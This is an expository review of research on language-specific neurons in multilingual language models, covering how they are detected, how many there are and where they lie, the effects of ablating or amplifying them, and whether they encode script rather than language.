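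In the study's control, moving random neurons in the same layers by an equally large amount raised the NLL by only 0.013 on average, compared with 1.20 for the selected neurons. This rules out the size of the shift as the cause. But because random neurons carry no signal about language, the control can't rule out that moving the selected neurons could raise the NLL by giving later layers a false signal about the language.

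The same calculation on the study's zero-ablation figures gives a per-neuron advantage over LAPE of about 2.4 times instead of 4.9. Under zero-ablation, the average damage per language is slightly smaller than with LAPE's neurons (0.37 against 0.41), but it comes from fewer neurons. The method seems to find more influential neurons, but roughly half of the reported advantage depends on the replacement value.

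The distribution-aware method has a clearer advantage over LAPE when researchers define a neuron's activation as the product of gate output and up-projection. In Llama-3.1-8B this product is positive on about 50% of tokens in every layer, so counting positive values gives little information about language. When the study selected neurons by the product instead of the gate output, LAPE's selectivity (damage to target languages divided by damage to others) fell from 22.8 to 4.5, while the distribution-aware method's fell only from 274 to 194.

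### How many there are

Tang and colleagues report about 23,000 language-specific neurons in Llama-2-70B. This total is not a discovery about the model, since the method keeps 1% of neurons and the model has 2.29 million. The division between languages is more informative:

| English | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 836 | 5,153 | 6,082 | 6,154 | 4,980 | 6,106 | 5,216 |

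These counts add up to about 34,500, so each neuron is assigned to one and a half languages on average. English has far fewer neurons than any other language. Tang and colleagues suggest that it needs fewer dedicated neurons because it dominates the model, making up 89.7% of the training data.

The distribution-aware results indicate that part of the shortage of English neurons comes from the detector, which misses neurons that have low activity on English text. But even the distribution-aware method finds fewer neurons for English than for French (780) or Indonesian (915) in Llama-3.1-8B. The share of training data does not fully explain the shortage either. In BLOOM, Tang and colleagues' layer counts add up to 2,823 neurons for Indonesian, 551 for Vietnamese and 445 for English, although Indonesian and Vietnamese make up only a few per cent of the training data.

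The choice of languages matters as well. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B. The distribution-aware study ran it on the same model with seven languages, which makes it possible to compare the counts at the same 1% cutoff:

| Language | Among 7 languages | Among 21 languages |
|---|---|---|
| French | 822 | 269 |
| Spanish | 619 | 298 |
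| Japanese | 871 | 638 |
| Chinese | 715 | 681 |
| English | 61 | 61 |

Some reduction is expected because more languages share the same 1%, and the two studies also used different text. But French lost two thirds of its neurons, while Chinese lost almost none. A likely reason is that the longer list includes Italian and Portuguese. A neuron active on Romance languages generally looks less specific when the list has four of them than when it has only French and Spanish, so whether a neuron counts as a "French neuron" depends on which other languages are on the list.

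Tibetan had the most neurons of the 21 languages, with 1,492, while Hindi had 781. Gurgurov and colleagues found that languages with non-Latin scripts tended to have more neurons, and they saw the same pattern in their other models.

### Where they lie

In Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language-specific neurons in the second layer, about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and over 1,000 in each of the last four. The 7,000 probably includes shared neurons more than once, because it matches the sum of the counts for the separate languages. Language-specific neurons therefore make up at most about a quarter of the second layer's neurons.

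Language-specific neurons are distributed differently in newer models. Gurgurov and colleagues studied 21 languages and found that these neurons in Llama-3.1-8B concentrate in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with a peak at layers 27 and 28 and only small rises near the start. The neurons also concentrate in late layers in two other model families, Mistral-Nemo and Aya-Expanse.

This contrast could have come from the larger set of languages. The layer counts published by Tang and colleagues and by the distribution-aware study allow a check, because they cover the same seven languages (six for BLOOM). The shares below are calculated from those counts:

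| Model | Layers | Detector | In the first five layers | In the last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | LAPE | 27% | 40% |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | LAPE | 24% | 44% |
| BLOOM-7B | 30 | LAPE | under 0.1% | 97% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | LAPE | 12% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | LAPE | 4% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Distribution-aware, single-language | 5% | 80% |

If the neurons were spread evenly, the first five layers of a 32-layer model would hold 16% of them and the last quarter would hold 25%. Llama-3.1-8B has far less than 16% in its first five layers even when tested with seven languages, so testing 21 languages does not explain its lack of an early cluster. A model's age also does not fully explain whether it has an early cluster, since BLOOM is older than Llama 2 and has almost no language-specific neurons in its first 20 layers. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest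 that architecture or training data may be responsible.

LAPE's activity threshold could also affect the pattern. LAPE applies one threshold to the whole model, but neurons in some layers are active much more often than in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate output is positive on 38% of tokens in the first layer, about 17% in some middle layers and 48% in the last, so neurons near either end can pass the threshold more easily. The late cluster is probably still real, because the distribution-aware method has no such threshold and finds even more of its neurons there. The first layer of this model also contains only 43 of LAPE's 4,587 neurons, despite its high activity.

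Other detection methods give less consistent results. Kojima and colleagues found language-specific neurons concentrated in both the first and last few layers of every model they tested, including smaller versions of BLOOM. They define neurons more broadly than Tang and colleagues, which may explain why their results differ. Zhao and colleagues, using PLND, found fewer language-specific units in the middle attention layers of Mistral, but about the same number across its MLP layers. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for languages and other broad contexts mainly in middle layers. Methods that compare activations between languages therefore provide good evidence that language-specific MLP neurons are concentrated in late layers, but this pattern doesn't hold for every definition of importance.

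Languages also differ in where their neurons lie within a single model. Around layer 60 of Llama-2-70B, French, Spanish and Indonesian each have about 160 to 210 language-specific neurons, while Chinese and Japanese each have fewer than 60. In the last layer, Chinese has 484 and Japanese has 438, roughly twice as many as each of the other three.

### Which languages share neurons

Several studies have found that Chinese and Japanese share neurons. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the neurons for these languages were common to both, and they attribute the overlap to shared written characters. They also report that neurons in larger models tend to be specific to one language.

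Almost all the neurons that the distribution-aware method finds for Chinese are shared with other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found just 27 neurons for Chinese alone, and replacing their activations had almost no effect. It found another 376 in groups that included Chinese, 232 of them in the group for Chinese and Japanese. Replacing the activations of those 232 raised the NLL by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. A method that looks only for single-language neurons would therefore find very few for Chinese.

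Gurgurov and colleagues found that languages in the same family share many neurons. Swedish and Danish share 290, which is between 67% and 76% of each language's total, depending on which of the paper's counts one uses. Dutch and Afrikaans share 250. Languages with non-Latin scripts share few neurons with Latin-script languages. Zhao and colleagues also report more overlap within families than between them.

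Kojima and colleagues, by contrast, found an overlap of less than 5% for every pair of languages in XGLM-564M, a small model. They score neurons by average precision, which makes low overlap likely. If a neuron is equally active on French and Spanish and inactive on everything else, only half of its top-ranked texts are French, so its average precision for French is about 0.5. Neurons that respond only to French would score higher and be selected instead.

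The small remaining overlaps did not follow language families either. French shared 93 of its 2,000 neurons with Chinese but only 57 with Spanish. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons would share about 18. In Llama-2-7B, however, Kojima and colleagues found more overlap between Chinese and Japanese than between other pairs.

Training data may also influence which languages share neurons. Among multi-language neurons that included English, the most common combination in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B was English, French and Spanish. In Qwen3-4B, it was English and Chinese, which use different scripts and are not closely related. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* attributes this to Qwen's heavier specialisation in Chinese.

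## What happens when language-specific neurons are switched off or amplified?

Switching off a language's neurons usually makes a model worse at writing in that language, and amplifying them can make it write in that language even when the prompt does not ask for it. But when the prompt already makes the language clear, amplifying them rarely improves the model's performance. Language-specific neurons seem to influence which language a model writes in more than how well it uses that language.

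### Switching off the neurons that LAPE selects

Tang and colleagues switched off each language's neurons in Llama-2-7B by setting their gate outputs to zero, then measured the change in perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. The large increases occurred mostly when the neurons and the text belonged to the same language. Chinese and Japanese were an exception, since switching off either language's neurons also raised perplexity on text in the other. BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2 showed a similar pattern.

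Other ways of choosing what to switch off worked less well. One method picks every neuron active on more than 95% of a language's tokens, and another looks for weights that further training changed by different amounts in different languages. Neither produced a clear diagonal, the pattern in which switching off the parts chosen for a language harms that language most.

The effect also depends on how many neurons are selected. When Tang and colleagues gradually enlarged the selection to 10% of all neurons, switching off the French ones damaged French more and more, and Spanish was the most affected of the other languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports a similar trade-off for its own method in two newer models, where larger sets were less selective.

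Perplexity on a language can rise even if the model hasn't lost its knowledge of that language. Suppose ablation halves the probability of every French token and moves the lost probability to English tokens. The NLL of each correct French token then rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, and perplexity doubles. Because the French tokens keep the same probabilities relative to one another, the model's French would be intact and only its choice of language would have changed.

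Tang and colleagues also looked at written answers. They had Llama-2-70B answer open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10:

| Language of the answers | Intact model | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Most harmful other set off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
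| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Ratings for every language fell most when its own neurons were switched off, and switching off random neurons made almost no difference on average. But the damage was less specific than in the perplexity grid. Across all ratings, switching off a language's own neurons lowered its rating by 1.39 points on average, and switching off another language's neurons lowered it by 0.63. French answers were almost as poor without the Spanish neurons as without the French ones.

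In one published example, switching off a model's Simplified Chinese neurons disrupted the language of its answer more than the content. Asked in Simplified Chinese to describe standing on the summit of Everest, the model still wrote about reaching the top and feeling excited, but it used Traditional characters and mixed in English sentences and romanised syllables.

### Choosing neurons by their relevance

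Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, object that a neuron can respond to a language without being necessary for it. They instead select neurons by their contribution to the output, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts from an output score and divides it among the units that produced it, one layer at a time, keeping the total the same. If three units contribute 7, 2 and 1 to a score of 10, those numbers are their relevances. The 7 is then divided among the first unit's own inputs, and so on down the network. An extension, AttnLRP, supplies rules for the parts of a transformer that are not simple sums.

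This gives each neuron one relevance value per text, and so a distribution of values for each language. Le and Li rank neurons by the kurtosis of that distribution:

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here R is the neuron's relevance on a text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R. Kurtosis is high when most of the variation comes from a few extreme values. After normalising the scores within each layer, the method selects neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others.

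Ranking neurons by kurtosis may not find the ones a language needs. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one Vietnamese text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98, while a neuron with high relevance on every Vietnamese text, varying slightly in a bell curve, has a kurtosis of only 3. Kurtosis also doesn't depend on the scale of the relevance values, so a neuron that contributes very little can still rank highly. Le and Li use kurtosis only to pick candidates, and base their conclusions on what happens when they set the candidates' outputs to zero.

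They summarise the result in a score called LangSpec-F1. If Δ is the drop in the target language's score, then:

precision = Δ / (Δ + largest drop in any other language)

recall = Δ / original score in the target language

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In Llama-2-7B, switching off CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy on the Vietnamese version of Belebele, a reading test, from 0.372 to 0.223, a drop of 0.149. The largest drop elsewhere was 0.106, from 0.458 to 0.352 on MMLU, an English exam-style test. Precision is the Vietnamese drop divided by the sum of the two drops, 0.149 / (0.149 + 0.106) = 0.58. Recall is the Vietnamese drop divided by the original Vietnamese accuracy, 0.149 / 0.372 = 0.40. LangSpec-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.47. In these calculations, any improvement in accuracy counts as a drop of zero.

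That was CRANE's best result on these tests, but LangSpec-F1 increases with the amount of damage as well as its specificity. If every language started with the same score and an intervention reduced them all to zero, precision would be 0.5 and recall would be 1, giving a LangSpec-F1 of 0.67.

The LAPE neurons had little effect in the same tests. Switching off a language's LAPE neurons lowered accuracy by 0.03 percentage points in English and 0.6 in Chinese, and raised it by 1.1 in Vietnamese. Switching off random sets of neurons lowered it by 3.3, 3.1 and 1.2 points respectively. Le and Li conclude that their method isolates language-specific components more precisely than methods based on activation.

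The raw scores make CRANE's own results look less specific. All three tests offer four options, so guessing scores about 0.25, and the intact model was not far above that: 0.458 in English, 0.347 in Chinese and 0.372 in Vietnamese. The following table gives the share of the accuracy above guessing that each CRANE set removed, calculated from Le and Li's scores:

| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
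|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE English | 53% | 69% | 75% |
| CRANE Chinese | 10% | 16% | 31% |
| CRANE Vietnamese | 51% | 67% | all |

By this measure, every set harmed Vietnamese most, including the sets for English and Chinese. The Chinese set also had a lower LangSpec-F1 than a random set (0.08 against 0.15). CRANE clearly finds influential neurons, but Vietnamese, which made up only 0.08% of Llama 2's training data, may be the easiest of the three languages to disrupt.

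The best evidence for a set of neurons specific to Vietnamese comes from the chat version of the same model. Le and Li switched off the neurons they had found in the base model, without searching again in the chat model. Switching off the Vietnamese set removed 77% of the chat model's above-chance accuracy in Vietnamese, but only 22% in Chinese and 13% in English. However, even in the chat model, switching off the English or Chinese set harmed Vietnamese the most.

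### Does the kind of test explain the disagreement?

Tang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts and writes text, whereas Le and Li's main tests are multiple-choice. Neurons that help a model write Vietnamese might contribute little when it only has to choose an option.

*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this explanation. Mondal and colleagues set LAPE neurons to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral Nemo. On XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. On XQuAD, where the model extracts the answer to a question from a passage, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell by between 9 and 33 points. Mondal and colleagues write that zeroing does not significantly degrade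 task performance, but for LAPE neurons this is true only of XNLI.

The kind of test cannot be the whole explanation, because Le and Li also repeated the open-ended test and found no consistent drop. Switching off LAPE neurons lowered the rating of English answers from 3.23 to 3.04, but raised it from 2.37 to 2.67 for Chinese and from 1.93 to 2.26 for Vietnamese. These ratings had little room to fall on a scale that starts at 1. The chat model's ratings, at about 7 to 8, had plenty of room to fall but also barely changed, going from 6.83 to 6.73 for Chinese and from 7.01 to 7.30 for Vietnamese.

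The two studies also differ in how much harm switching off random neurons does. In Tang and colleagues' ratings, it had almost no effect on average. In Le and Li's base model, switching off a random set the same size as the English one cut the rating of English answers from 3.23 to 2.10. Tang and colleagues' layer counts contain only 95 English neurons for Llama-2-7B, and removing 95 random neurons out of 352,256 should hardly matter. Le and Li probably switched off much larger sets. They may also define neurons more broadly, since they count every column of an MLP layer's projection matrices.

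Model size could also matter, because Tang and colleagues' ratings come from the 70-billion-parameter model. But their perplexity results come from the 7-billion-parameter model, so size alone does not explain the conflict. Measuring perplexity with Le and Li's LAPE sets switched off would show whether those sets behave like the ones Tang and colleagues switched off.

### What the model writes instead

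If a language's neurons mainly select the language, a model without them might give a sensible answer in another language. Gurgurov and colleagues saw this in Llama-3.1-8B when they switched off the neurons of more and more languages and asked it 70 questions in English. With only the English neurons off, the model switched to Spanish, French or Russian in a few cases. When the French neurons were also off, the answers that changed language were mainly in Russian. Once the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese neurons were off too, the model switched to Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

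Some English answers persisted throughout. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute this to the model's strong bias toward English, but it could also be because LAPE misses neurons that signal English by being inactive.

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that Type-1 neurons carry the input into a representation shared between languages and that Type-2 neurons carry the result into the output language, so switching off each type should cause different failures. In Llama-3-8B, switching off the top 1,000 Type-1 neurons produced gibberish. Switching off the top 1,000 Type-2 neurons also produced gibberish for many questions, but sometimes the model gave a coherent and relevant answer in another language, such as English. Those cases suggest that a model can work out an answer and still lose the ability to express it in the right language. The many gibberish answers show that these two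 abilities are hard to separate by removing neurons.

### Making a model write a particular language

Llama 2 sometimes answers in English when the question is in another language. To correct this, Tang and colleagues raised the activations of neurons specific to the question's language to their average for that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 0.40 to 0.99 for Indonesian, from 0.60 to 0.97 for Vietnamese and from 0.73 to 0.90 for French.

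They also describe the gain in quality as remarkable, but the average rating over six languages rose by only 0.16 points on the ten-point scale. The rating for Indonesian rose from 4.16 to 4.28, and the rating for Vietnamese fell from 3.70 to 3.57. GPT-4's ratings evidently depended little on whether an answer was in the right language, because the Indonesian rating hardly changed while the share of answers in Indonesian more than doubled.

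The intervention can also make a model answer in a different language from the question. In one example, Tang and colleagues asked a model about time management in Spanish, with its Spanish neurons switched off and its Chinese ones activated. The model gave fluent advice in Chinese, apart from the opening word, "Time".

Kojima and colleagues tested whether neurons can set the output language without a prompt. They gave each model only the marker that begins a text, fixed a language's neurons at their median values for that language, and generated 100 texts. In XGLM-564M, the average share of texts in the intended language rose from 9% to 88%. The method was much less effective in Llama-2-7B, where the average rose from 15% to 36% and French reached only 7%.

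In XGLM-564M, intervening on more neurons generally raised the share of texts in the target language, until the intervention covered between 1,000 and 10,000 of the highest-scoring neurons and the same number of the lowest-scoring ones. Beyond that, the quality of the text declined and eventually collapsed. These sets include attention outputs as well as MLP neurons, so the effect may not come entirely from the MLP neurons.

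Replacing an activation with a fixed value discards whatever the neuron was signalling about the current text. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore add to it instead:

new gate output = old gate output + average gate output for the target language

Gurgurov and colleagues tested whether changing the activation of language-specific neurons could control the language of a model's answers. They used six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, with the top 5% of neurons by LAPE, adding activation to the target language's neurons produced answers in that language 43% of the time. Also switching off the neurons for the question's language raised this to 55%. When they switched off those neurons but replaced the target neurons' activation instead of adding to it, the rate was 43%. The test checked only the language of each answer, and they say the quality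 and fluency of the answers need more study.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests methods of making a model answer in a target language, using 70 questions in 32 languages. Its score is the harmonic mean of how often the answer is in the target language and how relevant a second model judges it to be. In the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, changing LAPE neurons scored 80.1 on average, while asking the model to answer in the target language scored about 67. Shifting the residual stream by the difference between two languages' average vectors scored highest, at 84.5. The comparison favours the interventions somewhat, because each used the settings that had worked best in earlier trials.

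Scores varied widely around these averages. Changing LAPE neurons scored 96.5 for German, but 27.4 for Georgian, 20.8 for Maltese and 7.6 for Tibetan. Asking the model in English to answer in the target language scored 80.3 for Georgian, 68.7 for Maltese and 33.5 for Tibetan. The model could therefore write at least some Georgian and Maltese that changing the neurons did not bring out. Gurgurov and colleagues also found more LAPE neurons for Tibetan than for any other language they counted, so having many such neurons does not make a language easy to control.

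The meaning may also change, even when the language changes as intended. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which intervenes on the residual stream instead of neurons, found that strong or badly placed interventions can shift the meaning, break the formatting or make the answer nonsensical.

### What changes when the prompt names the language

Translation tasks can separate control of the output language from ability in that language. If a prompt says only "translate into a target language", a model can fail simply because the language is unspecified. Naming the language removes this cause of failure, so any further gain from amplifying neurons has to come from better translation.

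Kojima and colleagues ran this comparison on Llama-2-7B. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, ran a similar one on six models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs families. They used LAPE neurons and replaced each gate output with the highest average it had reached on any sentence in the target language. Both studies measured quality with BLEU, which scores the overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. The first two rows below are from Kojima and colleagues, and the others from Rahmanisa and colleagues:

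| Model and target language | Not named, intact | Not named, amplified | Named, intact | Named, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, German | 2.6 | 17.7 | 32.8 | 24.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Japanese | 0.3 | 10.4 | 24.3 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Portuguese | 1.3 | 25.3 | 36.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Indonesian | 1.1 | 25.0 | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Swahili | 0.3 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 14.9 |

In the first three rows, amplification helps a great deal when the prompt doesn't specify the language but hurts when it does. Indonesian and Swahili are exceptions, gaining two to three points even when the prompt names them. Such gains are in the minority, since Rahmanisa and colleagues found that amplifying a language's neurons when the prompt named the language lowered BLEU in 66 of 96 combinations of model and language.

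The output also tends to be in the language requested in the prompt, even when the activated neurons are specific to another language. When Kojima and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B for German translations while activating its French neurons, only 3% came out in French. But when they asked for Japanese while activating the Chinese neurons, 96% came out in Chinese. They suggest that Japanese and Chinese have similar activation patterns in this model.

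In weaker models, activating a language's neurons did not produce a translation. With its German neurons active, BLOOM-1.7B wrote German for 56% of the sentences in one set, but its BLEU score stayed at 1.3, and much of its output was unrelated to the original sentence. XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch".

### Side effects on other tasks and languages

Rahmanisa and colleagues report that amplifying language-specific neurons shifts the output towards the target language more than 90% of the time on average. Their measure is generous because it counts any increase in the probability of the correct answer in the target language, relative to the same answer in the original language, as a success, even if the model is still far more likely to answer in the original language.

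They also measured the effect on knowledge and reasoning, both when the amplified neurons matched the language of the task and when they belonged to another language. The ranges below cover the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the six models:

| Task | Same language | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Include-lite (regional knowledge) | +0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +0.5 |
| XWinograd (resolving ambiguous references) | −0.8 to +1.3 | −7.2 to −3.4 |
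| XCOPA (cause and effect) | −0.4 to +0.1 | −6.0 to −1.4 |

Amplifying the neurons for a task's own language improved results by up to 10% in some languages, but the average gains were close to zero. Amplifying neurons for a different language clearly reduced performance on the two reasoning tasks, perhaps because it pushed the model towards that language. For a few closely related languages, such as Indonesian and Malay, amplifying one language's neurons improved results in the other in some models.

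The results for English are harder to explain if the neurons only control which language the model uses. On XWinograd, amplifying the English neurons consistently lowered accuracy. Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest that these neurons may play a part in reasoning, but they did not test this directly.

### Can amplification improve ability in a language?

Mondal and colleagues tried to improve performance in languages with little training data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral Nemo on a task in English, then tested them in other languages while fixing the activations of the target language's neurons at their mean, 90th percentile, 10th percentile or zero. On XNLI, no intervention raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point in Vietnamese, Hindi or Urdu. For example, fixing LAPE neurons at their means changed Llama's accuracy from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi, from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu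 and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese.

On XQuAD the effects were larger and mostly negative. A few settings gained between two and five points, but none did so consistently. Fixing Mistral Nemo's Chinese LAPE neurons at their 90th percentile reduced exact matches from 47% to zero. The score for partial overlap with the correct answer fell only from 74.9 to 61.6, so the model was evidently still finding much of the right text.

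Mondal and colleagues also found no benefit from training the language-specific neurons. Whether they trained those for English, the target language or both, the results matched those from training random neurons. They suggest that the neurons are polysemantic, so overwriting them destroys information needed for the task. A simpler explanation may be enough for XNLI. The model only has to choose one of three labels, so neurons that select the output language contribute little.

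Gurgurov and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with their additive method. They found gains of up to 10–20% on some language pairs in translation, question answering and two classification tasks, although many pairs did not change and some got worse. Activating the target language's neurons usually helped, and activating those of a related language often did too. They attribute the difference from Mondal and colleagues' results to testing more languages, adding to activations instead of replacing them, and not training the models on the tasks first.

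They did not vary these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which one matters. The lack of training may be important, because an untrained base model often makes mistakes that have little to do with ability, such as answering in the wrong language. Activating the right neurons could correct those mistakes. Some gains were not specific to a language. Hindi and Urdu improved when Gurgurov and colleagues activated the neurons of almost any language, which they attribute to polysemantic neurons.

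### Neurons shared between languages

Neurons shared by two languages might help transfer ability from one to the other, even if neurons specific to one language do not. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took up this idea in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, in reply to Mondal and colleagues. They selected the neurons most often active in each language and treated those common to two languages as shared.

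BridgeX-ICL uses these neurons to choose a third language as a bridge and then mentions that language in the prompt, but it does not amplify the neurons. To translate a word from Indonesian to Hebrew, for instance, the model might go through Spanish. The method records the activations of the neurons that Indonesian and Hebrew share, and of those specific to each candidate bridge. It then chooses the candidate whose neurons' activations depend most strongly on those of the shared neurons, using a statistical measure that can detect nonlinear relationships.

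In Llama-3-8B, using a bridge language improved word translation considerably. With English as the bridge, accuracy from Arabic to Hebrew rose from 47.0% to 64.5%. But English is a good bridge for most language pairs, and BridgeX-ICL chose it for nine of the 15 that Xu and colleagues tested. Over the 12 pairs that did not include English, the bridges BridgeX-ICL chose improved accuracy by an average of 9.8 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for always using English. In Mistral-7B, always using English improved accuracy by an average of 5.0 points, compared with 4.1 for the chosen bridges.

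Most of the improvement therefore comes from having a bridge in the prompt, and only a little from using neurons to choose it. Xu and colleagues obtained these gains without changing any activations, so their results do not contradict Mondal and colleagues' finding that changing activations brings little benefit.

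## Do language-specific neurons encode a language, or its script and words?

Language-specific neurons seem to respond mainly to a language's written form, such as its characters and common words, and very little to its word order. Rewriting a language's text in another script changes many of the neurons that LAPE selects for that language. But script can't be the whole explanation, because five of the seven languages that Tang and colleagues tested (English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian) use the Latin alphabet, and LAPE still found neurons that distinguish them.

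### Hindi in Latin letters

The most direct test comes from Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, who studied Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They took the same sentences in 11 languages, including Hindi, Chinese, Russian and Korean, and used a standard program to romanize them, which means rewriting them in Latin letters. One version kept the diacritics (accents and similar marks) that the program uses to show pronunciation, and another removed them. They ran LAPE separately on each version and compared the neurons it selected for each language, using Jaccard similarity:

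J(A, B) = (neurons in both A and B) / (neurons in A or B or both)

If the neurons encoded a language regardless of how it is written, the Jaccard index J would be close to 1. It was typically below 0.3, and averaged about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. If two sets are the same size, they share about 20% of their neurons at a J of 0.11 and 40% at a J of 0.25. Random sets would share less than 1%. Verma and colleagues call the sets "near-disjoint", which is too strong for the larger model. The overlap more than doubled from the smaller Llama model to the larger one, although Verma and colleagues stress that the separation persists in larger models.

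The neurons for romanized text had almost no overlap with those for English, so Verma and colleagues conclude that the models do not treat romanized Hindi as a kind of English. But LAPE would probably produce a low overlap anyway, because it selects so few English neurons. *Language Arithmetics* counted 61 English and 781 Hindi neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. With those counts, J could not exceed 61/781, or 0.08, even if every English neuron were also a Hindi neuron.

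A more serious problem is that LAPE scores a neuron by comparing its activity across languages, and Verma and colleagues romanized all the languages at once. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Hindi tokens in either script, but on 5% of Bengali and Urdu tokens in their native scripts and 50% when they are romanized. It will count as a Hindi neuron only in the native-script run, although its response to Hindi is the same in both runs.

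The neurons that LAPE assigns to a language can change even when that language's text stays the same. Romanization leaves English text unchanged, yet Verma and colleagues found a set of neurons that LAPE assigned to English in the native-script run but not in the romanized run. This difference can only come from the changes to the other languages' texts. Romanizing one language at a time would avoid the problem.

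### Script or tokens?

A tokenizer splits the same Hindi word into entirely different tokens in the two scripts, so the neurons may be responding to the tokens rather than to the script. Verma and colleagues argue against this explanation because the overlap stays low well beyond the first layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, it peaks at about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16.

This rules out a difference confined to the input embeddings, but tokens could still be the cause. The last layers have to predict different tokens in the two scripts, so many of their neurons should differ even if the middle layers represent both texts in the same way. LAPE also excludes neurons that are about equally active on all languages, which are the ones most likely to carry a shared representation of meaning. A low overlap among the remaining neurons is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks such a representation.

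The two romanized versions provide a better test, since both use Latin script and differ only in their diacritics. The neurons LAPE selected for these two versions overlapped only slightly more than those it selected for native and romanized text. This suggests that spelling and tokens matter even within one script, because the two sets should have been nearly the same if script were decisive.

Romanized text might also activate different neurons because the model doesn't understand it. To check, Verma and colleagues had the models translate both versions into English and scored the results with BERTScore, which measures how close a translation is to a reference. These are the scores for Llama-3-8B:

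| Language | From native script | From romanized text |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 |

The model can clearly interpret romanized Russian and Bulgarian, so unfamiliarity with romanized text is an unlikely explanation for those two languages, though it remains plausible for Urdu and Korean.

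Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, studied the residual stream instead of selected neurons and found more sharing between scripts. They trained probes to tell native-script Hindi and Arabic from romanized versions of the same sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were close to chance in early layers and nearly perfect in late ones. Changing the output of five late attention heads made the model write Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, instead of Latin letters. No small group of heads had a comparable effect in the other direction, from Devanagari to Latin letters. The choice of script may therefore happen late and partly outside the MLP layers, although the heads could depend on signals that MLP neurons produce.

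### Word order and typology

Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words in each sentence and ran LAPE again. The overlap with the original neurons averaged about 0.6 and often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Korean, Thai and Chinese. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.6 share three quarters of their neurons. Korean puts spaces between words, but Chinese and Thai do not, so how much shuffling disrupts those two languages depends on how the program divides the text.

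The result is good evidence that most of these neurons do not depend on syntax. It doesn't show that they lack a more abstract representation of the language, because a shuffled French sentence is still obviously French. A neuron that encoded "this text is French" would produce the same result as one that detected common French words.

Some neurons might still reflect deeper properties of a language. Typology classifies languages by structural features such as word order and phonology (the sound system). Verma and colleagues tested whether a neuron's average activation in each language could predict these features and the language's family, measuring success with R², the share of variation that a prediction explains. Neurons that LAPE selected in both native and romanized text predicted typology best. Language family could be predicted from early layers, while phonology could be predicted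 mainly from the deepest ones.

These scores are hard to interpret. Each prediction is based on one data point per language, and the method reports the highest R² within each family of features, so some high scores will arise by chance. Related languages also often share a script. Even a real correlation would not show that the model uses the information.

### Replacing and removing the neurons

To find out which neurons matter, Verma and colleagues changed their activations while the models processed 100 sentences per language. In the romanization experiment, they replaced activations on Hindi text with averages from English text, and the reverse. In the shuffling experiment, they set activations to zero. The table shows perplexity after the change divided by perplexity before it:

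| Neurons changed | 1B, English | 1B, Hindi | 8B, English | 8B, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected in both scripts | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Selected in native script only | 1.50 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 7.74 |
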